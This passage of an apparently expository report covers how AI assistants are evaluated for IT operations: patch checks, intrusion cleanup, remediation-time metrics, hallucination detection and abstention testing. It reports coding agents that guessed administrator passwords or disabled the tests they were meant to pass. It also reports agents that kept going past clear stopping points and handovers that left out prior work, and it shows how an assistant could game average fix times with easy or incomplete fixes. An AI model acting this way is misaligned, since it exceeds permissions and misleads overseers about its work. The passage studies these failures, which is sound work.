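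The gap between the first and last columns is probably wider than it would be for everyday vulnerabilities, because Shen and colleagues chose only cases where the fix belongs away from the crash site. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the historical fix. To make it harder for agents to reproduce a known answer, the researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code.

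When the researchers reviewed the Codex patches that had passed all of these checks, 7% still left the cause partly unfixed. Weaker automatic checks let through far more bad patches. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), a review of a US government competition in automated patching, tested two reference agents. Reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's after they had passed every automatic check. Those agents used models from 2025, so the lower figure for Codex may be due to better models as well as better checks.

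Human fixes are also an imperfect standard. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an estimate that 7% of security patches fail to remove the flaw completely and another 5% add a new one. Iranmanesh and colleagues had exploits that still worked after the official fix for 40 of their 101 vulnerabilities, so an agent that matched those fixes exactly would have left the same gaps.

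A newly discovered flaw may not have an expert's fix to compare against. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing how the patched and unpatched programs behave on ordinary inputs instead. An engineer has to look at the differences, because a correct patch sometimes changes ordinary behaviour on purpose.

A patch can also create a flaw unrelated to the original exploit. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 agent runs and confirmed 170 results that passed the functional checks but were insecure. In 31% of the 170, the agent had introduced a new vulnerability. The model was GPT-4o-mini, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The study counts only insecure code that AI reviewers failed to stop, so it cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers catch a problem.

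### Upgrades, settings and isolation

Most companies fix flaws in other people's software by installing a new version, changing a setting, or cutting the affected machine off from the network. They usually check the fix by running the vulnerability scanner again. In research on code patches, *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) lists seven tools that likewise check a patch by rescanning the program.

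A clean rescan is evidence of a fix only if the same scan reported the flaw beforehand. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built ten compromised servers for testing agents. Attackers had entered one through flaws in the Java libraries Shiro and Fastjson, and another through Next.js, a web framework based on React. On both servers, the vulnerability scan found nothing while the flawed software was still installed, so a rescan would have been clean even if an assistant had done nothing.

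Even a scanner that recognises the flaw can miss the remaining risk. An upgrade replaces the files on disk, but the old program may keep running in memory until someone restarts it. A firewall rule may block the scanner but leave the server open to a partner's network. The fix may also disappear later, when new servers start from an old template. It is safer to send a harmless version of the attack to every running server, from each network an attacker might use, and to repeat this after the next deployment. In *SecRespond*, few models recommended replaying the attack after upgrading Next.js.

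Security fixes can also cause outages. An upgrade includes every other change made since the old version, and teams are often in a hurry. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against the React flaw. Engineers were gradually raising the amount of a request that its firewall could inspect from 128 KB to 1 MB. They then changed an internal testing tool, and this second change triggered an outage. According to TechInformed, the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served.

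A security fix needs a canary and a tested rollback like any other change, but rolling it back reopens the flaw. The assistant's plan should therefore include a temporary protection in case of a rollback, such as turning off the affected feature.

### Intruders who are already inside

Upgrading vulnerable software does not remove an attacker who has already broken in. *SecRespond* tests how well agents respond to such break-ins. The researchers attacked eight Linux servers and two Windows servers over the network, then saved a copy of each disk. An agent receives the copy along with a security product's alerts, vulnerability scan and configuration checks, and writes reports and a remediation plan. Three LLM judges score the reports and plan against 280 checkpoints, with separate marks for detection and planning. On a sample of 60 checkpoints, the judges agreed closely with a security expert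 (a weighted kappa of 0.94).

Only 30% to 40% of the attackers' actions could raise an alert. The rest left only changed files and settings on the disk. Of the 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79% for detection and 66% for planning, but it refused to work on one of the ten servers, and its average excludes that server. GPT-5.5 scored 71% for detection and 36% for planning.

Models were good at following alerts. On average they scored 75% for detecting malicious programs, files and network addresses, but 59% for detecting persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder keep access after a restart or clean-up. Even the weaker agents did much better on persistence than a conventional disk scanner, which scored 2%.

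On the server attacked through Log4j, a Java logging library, most models found the flaw and the malicious programs. All of those outside the GPT family missed a login key the attacker had added and a script that ran at every login. An engineer who followed such a report would upgrade Log4j and delete the malicious programs, but the attacker could still log in with the key. On the Shiro server, models searched the files and running programs but largely overlooked a backdoor inside the database.

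The plans tended to stop after the obvious step. Many included ending a malicious process but not replacing the passwords the attacker had copied, or checking that the real service still worked.

No model found and fixed every problem on any of the ten servers. For this job, that matters more than an average of 79%, because one missed key is enough to let the intruder back in.

Some of the weakness comes from how the agents work, and a better routine can reduce it. Wang and colleagues gave several models an incident-response team's written procedures, which contained no answers for the test servers. Claude Opus 4.7's score for detecting persistence rose from 68% to 88%, and its score for planning the removal from 49% to 75%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell 12 points on the Shiro server, perhaps because it stopped searching at the end of the procedures' list.

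Newer models may do better than these 23, but the agents only wrote plans, and carrying them out could reveal further mistakes. An evaluator can check for these by running a plan on a copy of the server and then trying each of the attacker's ways back in.

### Mean time to remediate

Mean time to remediate is the average time from a chosen starting point until a vulnerability is fixed. Suppose a flaw becomes public on 1 March. The organization's scanner detects it on 11 March, a manager assigns it on 15 March, and the team finishes the fix on 25 March. The time to remediate is 24 days measured from disclosure, 14 from detection, or 10 from assignment.

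Measuring fix time from assignment covers the work of the team or assistant but leaves out time spent in the queue. Measuring from detection leaves out the delay before a scan finds the flaw, so a company that scans less often may appear faster. Disclosure is the best of the three starting points for measuring risk, because attackers can read the announcement too. If the company installs the flawed software after disclosure, the clock should start at installation. For a flaw in the company's own code, it should start when the code goes live.

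Timing should stop when the last running copy of the affected software has passed its checks. If somebody later finds a variant of the exploit that still works, the evaluator should reopen the case with its original start date. Otherwise an assistant can improve its average resolution time with quick, incomplete patches.

Most dashboards also distort the average by including only closed cases, which leaves out any flaw that nobody has fixed. Statisticians call these open cases censored.

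Suppose the shop has two serious flaws on its public website and eight minor ones in internal tools, all disclosed on the same day. The team gives each serious flaw a weight of 20 and each minor one a weight of 1. The table compares fixing the serious flaws first with letting an assistant close the easy ones first.

| | Serious first, all fixed | Easy first, on day 40 | Easy first, all fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
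| Time to fix each serious flaw | 10 days | Still open | 60 days |
| Time to fix each minor flaw | 30 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Mean time to remediate, closed cases | 26 days | 5 days | 16 days |
| Weighted exposure | 640 | 1,640 | 2,440 |

On day 40, the assistant appears to have cut the average fix time from 26 days to 5, but exposure is already more than twice as high and still growing. Including the open cases isn't enough to correct this, because even once every flaw is closed, the average is ten days shorter than when serious flaws are fixed first, while exposure is almost four times as high.

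The last row adds up the days each flaw was open, multiplied by its weight. If flaw $i$ has weight $w_i$, starts on day $s_i$ and closes on day $c_i$, the exposure up to day $T$ is

$$E(T) = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl(\min(c_i, T) - s_i\bigr)$$

For a flaw that is still open, days are counted up to day $T$. Dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights, here 48, gives a weighted mean in days. The mean is 13 days when serious flaws are fixed first and 51 days when easy ones are fixed first.

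The weights are a judgment about how easily an attacker can reach each flaw, whether attackers are already exploiting it, and what an intruder could access. The team should therefore set them before the assistant starts and check whether other reasonable weights change the result. Here, fixing the easy flaws first increases total exposure whenever a serious flaw weighs more than twice as much as a minor one.

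The same method works for a fix that reaches servers at different times. If the shop upgrades 38 of its 40 servers on day 3 and the last two on day 30, it accumulates 38 × 3 + 2 × 30 = 174 vulnerable server-days. A ticket closed on day 3 would record three days and omit the additional 27 days that two servers stayed vulnerable.

A company that can't agree on weights can report the share of serious flaws fixed within a deadline, such as 14 days, counting any still open after the deadline as misses. In the example, that share is 100% if the serious flaws are fixed first and zero if the easy ones are.

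## Detecting hallucinations and testing abstention

A test can show that a repair held or that a patch blocks an exploit, but engineers often have to act on an assistant's report before anyone can run a test. Evaluators also need to know how often these reports contain things the assistant made up, and whether the assistant stops and asks when it doesn't know enough.

In IT operations, "hallucination" covers several kinds of mistake that need different checks. The examples in the table come from the shop's slow payment page, where the true cause is the unindexed lookup in the overnight release.

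| Mistake | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim about telemetry | "Checkout's error rate reached 12% at 11:40", when no metric shows this | The error-rate metric |
| Invented host, flag or resource | A command to restart `orders-db-3`, when the shop has only two database servers | The inventory of servers |
| False causal link between real events | "The certificate renewal at 11:38 caused the slowdown" | A map of what uses the certificate, or a test that repeats the renewal |
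| Baseless action | Emptying a cache that nothing in the investigation points to | The record of the investigation |

The false causal link is the hardest to catch because the renewal and the slowdown both happened. A model that has to name a cause can also easily make this mistake. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the errors in CloudIR-Bench to hallucination and faulty reasoning, which they trace to incident reports with too little context. In those cases, the models often supplied a plausible-sounding cause.

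### Counting unsupported statements

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, define a rate for written output:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{sentences with an unsupported assertion}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

An assertion is unsupported if the sources the assistant may use do not back it up. The unsupported-assertion rate is the percentage of sentences that contain such an assertion. If two of the 20 sentences in an incident summary do, the rate is 10%. Sentences that assert nothing, such as questions, count toward the total, so an assistant could halve this rate by adding 20 of them.

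Counting unsupported claims is more exact than counting unsupported sentences. "Latency rose at 11:40 because the database ran out of connections" makes three claims, two about events and one about the causal link between them. If only the causal link lacks support, the whole sentence counts as unsupported even though two of its three claims are supported. Ali and colleagues still use the sentence as their working unit because that is what a reviewer reads, and they compare the two counts on a subset.

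The rate measures whether the permitted sources support a claim, not whether the claim is true. If an assistant states from memory that the shop's database accepts 100 connections, the claim counts as unsupported until the assistant has read the setting, even if the number is right. In operations, the permitted sources would normally be telemetry, the current configuration, change records and the manuals for the installed versions.

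General hallucination scores do not transfer to operations. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists TruthfulQA and FActScore among the usual measures. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, while FActScore splits a text into single facts and checks each against a reference source. Both mostly test public knowledge that changes slowly. No model could recall how many connections a shop's database had open at 11:40, because the number was never in its training text and had probably changed a minute later. An assistant that looks everything up may therefore be safer than one that relies on an excellent memory, even if it recalls few facts itself.

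Recall matters more for details such as command flags, although these also change between versions. Scores from other office work are also a poor guide. In a bank's trial of AI-drafted credit memos, the best model had a hallucination rate of 1.6%, but it worked from a fixed set of documents. An evaluator has to measure the rate on operational incidents, with the assistant's tools connected.

### Actions that bring recovery no closer

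An action is not true or false, so it needs another definition. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, count an action as a hallucination if it does not reduce the expected time remaining:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{t+1} \mid a_0,\dots,a_t] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[T_t \mid a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $T_t$ is the time still needed as of just before that action, assuming every later choice is the best available. Patching a nonexistent vulnerability is a hallucination because it makes no progress, and so is shutting down an unrelated component, because it creates more work. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) used an earlier, narrower definition, under which an action was a hallucination only if it left the expected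 time exactly the same. Read literally, that definition would have excluded the harmful shutdown.

The newer definition correctly counts a prudent diagnostic step as progress, even though the step repairs nothing. Suppose the release and the noon traffic are equally likely causes of the slow page, and either fix takes ten minutes. Reading a trace takes two minutes and shows which one is the cause. The best plan is therefore to read the trace and then apply the right fix, which takes twelve minutes in total. Once the assistant has read the trace, ten minutes remain.

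A precaution can fail the same test because it doesn't shorten the remaining repair time. If the assistant copies the orders table before adding an index, the remaining time is ten minutes both before and after the copy. Copying the table would therefore count as a hallucination, although many engineers would insist on it. Hammar and colleagues avoid this problem for forensic evidence by making its preservation one of the conditions for recovery.

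A fast but harmful fix can pass under this definition if the evaluator chooses too narrow an endpoint for recovery. Suppose the assistant deletes all orders older than a week, which makes the lookup fast again. If recovery only means a fast payment page, the deletion cuts the remaining time from ten minutes to zero and looks like an excellent fix. If recovery also requires intact orders, the deletion adds hours of work and counts as a hallucination.

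The definition also does not require an action to be based on evidence, so a wild guess that happens to shorten the incident does not count as a hallucination. For each action, an evaluator should record separately whether evidence supported it and whether it helped.

### Checks against the system

An existence check looks up every host, service, flag and resource that the assistant names. It takes almost no effort and catches nearly all invented names if the inventory is current. During an incident, a new server may be missing from the inventory and a crashed one may already have disappeared, so the check should use the inventory as it stood at the time. An existence check also passes anything real, even if it is the wrong thing. It would have passed the storage volume in the PocketOS deletion, because that volume existed.

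The same method works for connections between services. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) asked models to trace how faults had spread through two demonstration systems, and checked whether each proposed path existed on a map of the system. In one setup, models could consult the map with tools as they reasoned. The smaller of two Qwen 3 models consulted it in only 23% of its runs, and just 1% of its top-ranked paths on one of the systems existed. For Llama 3.3, a much larger model, the figure on that system was 62%. This check reliably identifies invented paths, but it can't show that an existing path is the correct one.

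A claim check compares a statement with the logs or metrics it describes. It is quickest when the assistant has to write its evidence in a form that someone can look up. Reports from *Log-Insight* (2026), a system that diagnoses incidents from logs, give exact figures, such as one host address appearing in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the success logs. Engineers can verify such figures in under 30 seconds by querying the log database. A claim like "the database was struggling" takes longer to check because someone must first decide which metric would show it.

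A claim that can't be checked because data is missing needs its own label. If the shop does not record connection counts, a claim about them is unsupported but could be true. *GSAR* (2026), a method for checking the claims of diagnostic agents, therefore separates ungrounded claims from those that the evidence contradicts. An engineer can look for more data on an ungrounded claim but should drop a contradicted one.

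Claim checks miss selective reporting, as when an assistant quotes three real error messages and leaves out a fourth that points to a different cause. They also cannot confirm a causal link, although they can rule some out. The certificate renewal cannot have caused a slowdown that began before it, or one in a service that does not depend on the certificate. Riddell and colleagues recommend automatic checks of both timing and dependencies. A link that passes both checks may still need an experiment to confirm it, such as repeating the renewal on a test copy, which can take hours.

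### Checks that use a model

Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning. If five answers name five different hosts as the source of a fault that can only be on one, at least four are wrong. This catches details the model makes up differently each time. It misses errors the model repeats, such as attributing every fault to the latest release, and it can raise a false alarm when several different actions would work. Five runs also use about five times as much compute as one.

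Lookahead uses the model to predict the consequences of an action. In the 2025 method by Hammar and colleagues, a small model proposes three actions at each step of the response to a cyberattack. For each action, it simulates the rest of the recovery three times, continuing until the attack is over, the evidence is safe and the service is running again. The method then picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

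The researchers tested this on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. They graded the proposed actions against response plans they had written from each dataset's record of the attack.

| Method | Actions to recover | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.5 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Without lookahead | 20.9 | 15.9% | 7.8% |
| Without extra training on incidents | 25.7 | 20.5% | 12.6% |
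| Gemini 2.5, the next best | 16.2 | 11.1% | 3.3% |

Lookahead roughly halved the share of ineffective actions, a category that includes hallucinations and actions with unnecessary steps. Extra training helped even more. The frontier models in the comparison are now old, so the differences between versions of the method are more informative than its lead over Gemini.

The measured hallucination rate fell roughly in a straight line as the researchers added candidates, far more slowly than theory predicts. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being a hallucination and the chances are independent, all three should be hallucinations only 0.8% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to the small number of simulations. Another likely reason is that the candidates and the simulations reflect the same model's misunderstandings. If a model wrongly attributes an outage to a cache, it will probably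 also predict that emptying the cache ends the outage. The researchers still advise that a human check most actions before anyone carries them out.

Their 2026 method adds a way to abstain. The model again proposes three actions and predicts the remaining time $T^i$ after each. The system then calculates how closely the predictions agree:

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(T^i-\overline{T}\right)^2\right)$$

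$N$ is the number of candidates, $\overline{T}$ is the average prediction, and $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.9, controls how much disagreement lowers $\lambda$. If all three predictions are four further actions, $\lambda$ is 1 and the system goes ahead. If one of them is five instead, $\lambda$ is about 0.82, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the system abstains. It then gets feedback on the rejected action, from a replica of the system or from an expert, and tries again.

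The formula compares predicted recovery times, not the actions themselves. It would treat "restart the database" and "leave the database alone" as in perfect agreement if the model predicted the same recovery time for both.

To set the threshold, the researchers collected 100 cases in which the preferred action was a hallucination and chose a value that should let at most 5% of similar hallucinations past the check. This guarantee assumes that new incidents resemble the collected ones, and it does not limit the share of sound actions that the check rejects.

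Hammar and colleagues measured both the benefits and drawbacks of abstention. Without it, the probability of a hallucination rose from 2% to 6%. With it, the system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. The average "recovery time", which counts actions rather than minutes and excludes feedback requests, was 12.0, against 16.2 for the best frontier model. If each request took ten minutes, the requests would add more than 20 minutes to a real incident on average.

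LLM judges can assess a whole line of reasoning, which fixed checks cannot. Riddell and colleagues read records of investigations and drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures. Several are hallucinations in the sense used here:

- Fabricated evidence is an alert, metric, log or trace that does not appear in the data.
- Spurious causal attribution is a causal link that neither the alerts nor the system map supports.
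- Simulation or role confusion means treating an imagined tool result as a real one.

Some model errors are faults of method, such as anchoring bias, which means settling on one explanation too early. The researchers ran six open models on 300 recorded failures, 48,000 runs in all, and had GPT-5 label 3,073 of the records. Weakly supported statements within a single diagnosis were the most common type of error on average.

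The failures that best predicted a wrong diagnosis were anchoring bias, repeating steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily and failing to revise a belief after new evidence. Accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower when any one of them occurred. Fabricated evidence was not among them, so an assistant can reach the right diagnosis in a report that contains invented evidence, and a low hallucination rate does not guarantee correct diagnoses.

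Part of this pattern comes from the test's design. Every case had exactly one fault, but models had to give three possible explanations even if they were confident of only one. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models strained to come up with the extra explanations. Requiring three answers will produce unsupported claims, so an evaluator should let the assistant give fewer, or none.

A judge cannot recognise a fabricated log line unless it is also given the real logs, and long records make judging expensive. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the records GPT-5 had labelled and report a kappa of 0.92, but they do not specify whether this measures their agreement with each other or with GPT-5.

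Ali and colleagues describe a way to correct a judge that people have checked on a random sample:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{judge's rate on everything} - (\text{judge's rate} - \text{human rate})_{\text{sample}}$$

Suppose a judge marks 12% of all sentences as unsupported. On a random sample it marks 13%, while engineers mark 8% of the same sentences. The judge's rate is five points too high on the sample, so the corrected overall rate is 7%. This corrects the total but does not show which sentences the judge marked wrongly.

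### How many warnings are right

Suppose an assistant's reports contain 1,000 claims, and 50 of them are unsupported. A detector finds 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are correct, because sound claims far outnumber unsound ones. At 30 seconds per flag, an engineer would need about 68 minutes to check them all, compared with eight hours to check every claim. The detector is therefore useful for a review after the incident, though probably not during an outage.

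Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more here than finding more errors does. If the detector flagged only 2% of sound claims, 68% of its 59 flags would be correct. If it found every unsupported claim but still flagged 10% of the sound ones, only 34% of its flags would be correct.

The share of correct flags also rises when the assistant hallucinates more. If 300 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same detector would raise 310 flags, and 77% would be correct. A supplier's figure for this share therefore means little without the hallucination rate of the assistant the supplier tested.

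Nor is the share of flagged claims a hallucination rate. It is 13.5% here, nearly three times the true 5%. An evaluator who knows the detector's two error rates can correct for them, as with wrong labels in incident records:

$$\frac{0.135-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 0.05$$

Measuring those error rates by random sampling would require a large sample, because only ten of the 865 unflagged claims are unsupported and a sample of 100 would contain about one. It takes less work to plant errors in a sound report, for example by changing a host name or a percentage, and count how many the detector finds. Ali and colleagues use planted defects to measure how many errors human reviewers catch. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, so this method probably gives an upper limit on the detector's catch rate.

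### Confidence and coverage

An assistant that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can abstain, meaning it declines to conclude or act and asks for evidence or human help. The table shows invented results for 100 diagnoses, grouped by the assistant's stated confidence. The last two columns show the results if it answers only at that confidence level or higher.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Coverage | Risk |
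|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 40% | 5% |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 70% | 11% |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 90% | 20% |
| 40% | 10 | 2 | 100% | 26% |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the assistant is right. At the two higher levels, the agreement is exact. At the 60% level the assistant is right only half the time, and at the 40% level only a fifth of the time. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by the number of diagnoses $n_b$ in each group $b$:

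$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{stated confidence}_b\bigr|$$

This gives 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.04. But even an assistant with an error of zero can be useless for deciding which diagnoses to trust. It would have that error on these 100 cases if it stated 74% confidence in every diagnosis, since 74 are right.

A coverage–risk curve plots the share of cases the assistant answers (coverage) against the share of those answers that are wrong (risk), and it shows whether the assistant's confidence is useful. If the organization will accept at most 10% wrong diagnoses, the assistant should answer only at 95% confidence and pass the other 60 cases to engineers. For the assistant that always states 74%, no threshold can separate the good diagnoses from the bad. The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of incidents and measure the risk on another.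 Risk estimates from small groups are also unreliable. Two errors in 40 answers, for example, are compatible with a true risk of anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

A model's stated confidence often fails these tests. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes an assistant for Kubernetes incidents, dropped the model's own confidence score because it was poorly calibrated and varied between runs of the same case. It replaced the score with a label based on how many tool calls succeeded and how many other sources, such as similar past incidents, contributed. The label will be the same whenever the investigation is the same. But it measures how much evidence the assistant gathered, and a model can draw the wrong conclusion from plenty of evidence, so the label needs testing for calibration too.

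Comparisons between assistants should hold coverage fixed. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) compares repair methods with each passing about 34% of incidents to a human. Its success rate includes incidents that a human resolved after the handover, so if handover rates varied, a method could improve its score by handing over more of the hard cases.

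### Testing when an assistant stops

A test of abstention needs both incidents where the assistant should stop and incidents where it should continue. It should stop, for example, when telemetry is missing, when the evidence fits two causes equally well, or when a repair needs permissions it lacks. It should continue with ordinary solvable incidents and with brief faults that clear on a second attempt.

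The test also needs controls with no fault, such as a healthy shop with a badly set alert, where the right answer is that nothing is broken. If every test case contains a fault, an assistant that always blames something is never penalized for it. Combined scores can hide this habit even when half the cases are healthy. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults from logs, warns about models that call nearly every incident an anomaly. On an even split, a model that did so every time would find all the faults, and half of its alarms would be right. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two rates, would be a moderate-looking 0.67, even though the model cannot tell a fault from normal operation.

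StopScore summarises performance on the cases for stopping and for carrying on. It is the share of cases in which the assistant rightly stopped, minus the share in which it stopped needlessly. Suppose an assistant stops in 42 of 50 cases where it should and in six of 50 where it should not:

$$\text{StopScore} = \frac{42}{50} - \frac{6}{50} = 0.72$$

An assistant that always or never stops scores zero, but very different assistants can share the same score. The last two columns apply each assistant's rates to 1,000 incidents, including 50 in which it should stop.

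| Assistant | Rightly stopped | Needlessly stopped | StopScore | Missed stops in 1,000 | Needless stops in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 42 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 0.72 | 8 | 114 |
| Bold | 36 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.72 | 14 | 0 |
| Cautious | 50 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0.72 | 0 | 266 |

The cautious assistant would interrupt engineers unnecessarily 266 times, while the bold one would continue in 14 incidents where it should have stopped. Which is better depends on what an unwarranted action could damage and who has to answer the calls, so the evaluator should report both rates with the score.

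*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents give up too early or persist too long. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable software repairs and interferes with the agent's working environment in up to twelve ways. Some obstacles need outside help, such as a source folder that the agent has no permission to change, so an agent that never gives up fails these cases. Others clear after a retry, so an agent that gives up at the first error fails them. In one condition, the reported bug is already gone.

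For each obstacle that does not clear by itself, a program marks the step at which the agent has seen enough to recognise it, similar to evidence closure for a diagnosis. With the protected folder, the agent has seen enough only after its edit is refused and then its attempt to change the permissions is also refused. Agents reached this point after about 7.5 steps on average, out of a maximum of 80.

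Across eight models, agents collected enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, yet in about a third they continued until they ran out of steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. All the unsafe requests the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop, so better diagnosis alone would not have prevented them.

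When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool also led to a few premature handovers on tasks that would have recovered. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used it and hardly improved. A stopping score therefore measures a model together with its tools and instructions, and the test should give the assistant the same way to call for help that it will have in production. Bilal and colleagues also recommend a fixed budget for each autonomy level. This limits wasted effort, but an agent can still do damage before the budget runs out.

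For a good handover, an agent must stop in time and also explain the obstacle and its work so far. Chen and colleagues found that agents almost always named the obstacle when they asked for help, but in 35.7% of requests they only partly described what they had already done and checked. An engineer who receives such an incomplete request may have to repeat the work. An agent can also stop by wrongly declaring a repair finished, but tests of the repaired system should catch this.

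The longest record of abstention in production comes from a system without a language model. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which finds the failed cable or switch behind incidents in Microsoft Azure's data-centre networks. At any moment, between 0.3% and 1% of the links in such a network show a fault, usually a harmless one. An earlier system added up weighted warning signs and identified the component with the highest total as the cause, so it always picked a component, even when the network was not at fault. Between 18% and 22% of its results were false positives.

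CoreSec instead gives each data source a role. Some sources are essential, and CoreSec abstains if their data is missing or out of date. Others are strong enough to establish a conclusion alone, while the weakest can only add support to one. Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, false positives fell below 1%. Abstentions fell from 10% at first to 1.5% in the most recent six months. Gaikwad and Pandey count every abstention as a missed diagnosis. The false positive rate has to be read alongside the abstention rate, because a system that abstained on nine incidents in ten could also keep its false positives below 1%.

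## Defining and calculating mean time to safe resolution

An assistant that stops and asks for help may avoid a mistake, but users have to wait until somebody answers. An evaluator therefore has to measure time as well as correctness, in a way that does not reward a quick repair that fails an hour later.

Mean time to safe resolution has no agreed definition, and the closest published metrics cover only part of it. In *Introducing Mean Time to Clean Recovery*, a 2025 white paper from the backup company Commvault and the IT services company Kyndryl, Bradley and Thomson measure how long an organization takes to restore critical applications with validated data after a cyberattack, including the time spent checking backups for malware. IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time to Safe State*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, gives an international definition from 2013 in which the clock stops once a dangerous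 fault can no longer do harm. Shutting down the plant is enough, even if nobody has repaired anything. An online shop would meet that definition as soon as somebody switched it off, so for a service that people depend on, the definition must also require that the service works.

### What MTTR can mean

The usual measure, MTTR, has several meanings. The table takes four from *Incident response metrics*, a guide by Rootly, which sells incident-management software, and applies them to the shop's slow payment page. Latency rose at 11:40. Suppose the alert fired at 11:45, the engineer started work at 11:50, the rollback restored normal speed at 12:20, and the team finished the refunds and the corrected lookup at 11:40 the next day.

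| Meaning of the R | Clock starts | Clock stops | Shop's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | The alert fires | Somebody starts work | 5 minutes |
| Recovery | The failure begins | Users have the service back | 40 minutes |
| Repair | Repair work begins | The fix is in place and tested | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| Resolve | The failure begins | The underlying issue is fixed | 24 hours |

Other organizations use the same words differently. *Mean time to repair*, from the storage-industry association SNIA, starts the repair clock at the failure. Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* includes in "resolve" the time spent preventing the issue from happening again. The International Electrotechnical Commission has tried to settle on one meaning. *Mean time to restoration* (2015), in its online vocabulary Electropedia, reserves MTTR for restoration and marks "repair" and "recovery"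 as deprecated. But Electropedia's *restoration* (2015) requires only that the system is up again, whether or not damage was done in the process.

GitLab's *Incident Metrics* defines MTTR as the median, not the mean, time from the start of customer impact to mitigation over the past 30 days. The target is under 30 minutes. If nobody recorded when the impact began, GitLab uses the time somebody declared the incident, which tends to shorten the result. If nobody recorded the mitigation, it uses the time of resolution, which tends to lengthen it. The shop's incident would count as 40 minutes, whether or not customers got their refunds. These rules are reasonable for measuring how soon users get a service back, but they were not designed to show whether a repair lasted or did damage.

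The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) requires European financial firms to measure an incident's duration until it is resolved and, separately, its downtime until the service returns to its earlier level. If the outage delays work, the downtime continues until the firm has caught up. For example, a bank that restores its payment system at noon but clears the backlog of transfers at three records downtime until three.

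These endpoints are useful only if someone records them. *How Good is Your Data?* (2019) examined 188 security incident records and could calculate the time to resolution for only 62. The average of just under 12 days therefore covers about a third of the incidents, and the rest may have had quite different resolution times.

### The clock and its conditions

For time to safe resolution, the clock should start when users first feel the impact. It stops when the service-level indicators return within their bounds, provided that

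- they stay there for a fixed window,
- the fault does not recur during a longer follow-up period,
- no action left the permitted scope, and
- protected data are intact.

If $s_i$ is the start of incident $i$, $r_i$ is the moment of safe resolution, and there are $n$ incidents, then

$$\text{Mean time to safe resolution} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i)$$

The window confirms the resolution but does not add to the resolution time. If latency returns to normal at 12:20 and stays there for a day, the indicators count as restored at 12:20.

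When a condition fails, the clock keeps running until somebody has corrected the problem. In the shop example, it would run until the duplicate payments were refunded the next day. The same applies to an action outside the permitted scope. If checkout was given full control of the database, the clock stops only after somebody has removed the extra permission and checked that nobody used it. The evaluator should also count the violation separately, because Bilal and colleagues warn against letting a good score elsewhere compensate for a safety violation. If nobody can undo the damage, $r_i$ does not exist and the formula cannot be used.

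Starting the clock at user impact gives the assistant credit for early detection. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent for large-scale infrastructure whose own sensitive alerts fire about half an hour before the alerts that engineers see. A clock that started at the first alert would count that half hour against the agent. Because people tend to declare incidents late, evaluators often have to reconstruct the start time from logs afterwards, and they should do this the same way for incidents with and without the assistant.

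### Twenty incidents, five averages

Suppose a company resolves 20 incidents without an assistant in an average of 60 minutes, and every repair holds. It uses the assistant in another 20 comparable incidents. It resolves 17 of these in 30 minutes each, and those repairs hold. It closes the other three at 20 minutes, but they reopen at 140 minutes and reach a safe resolution at 260.

| How the company counts | Calculation | Average in minutes |
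|---|---|---|
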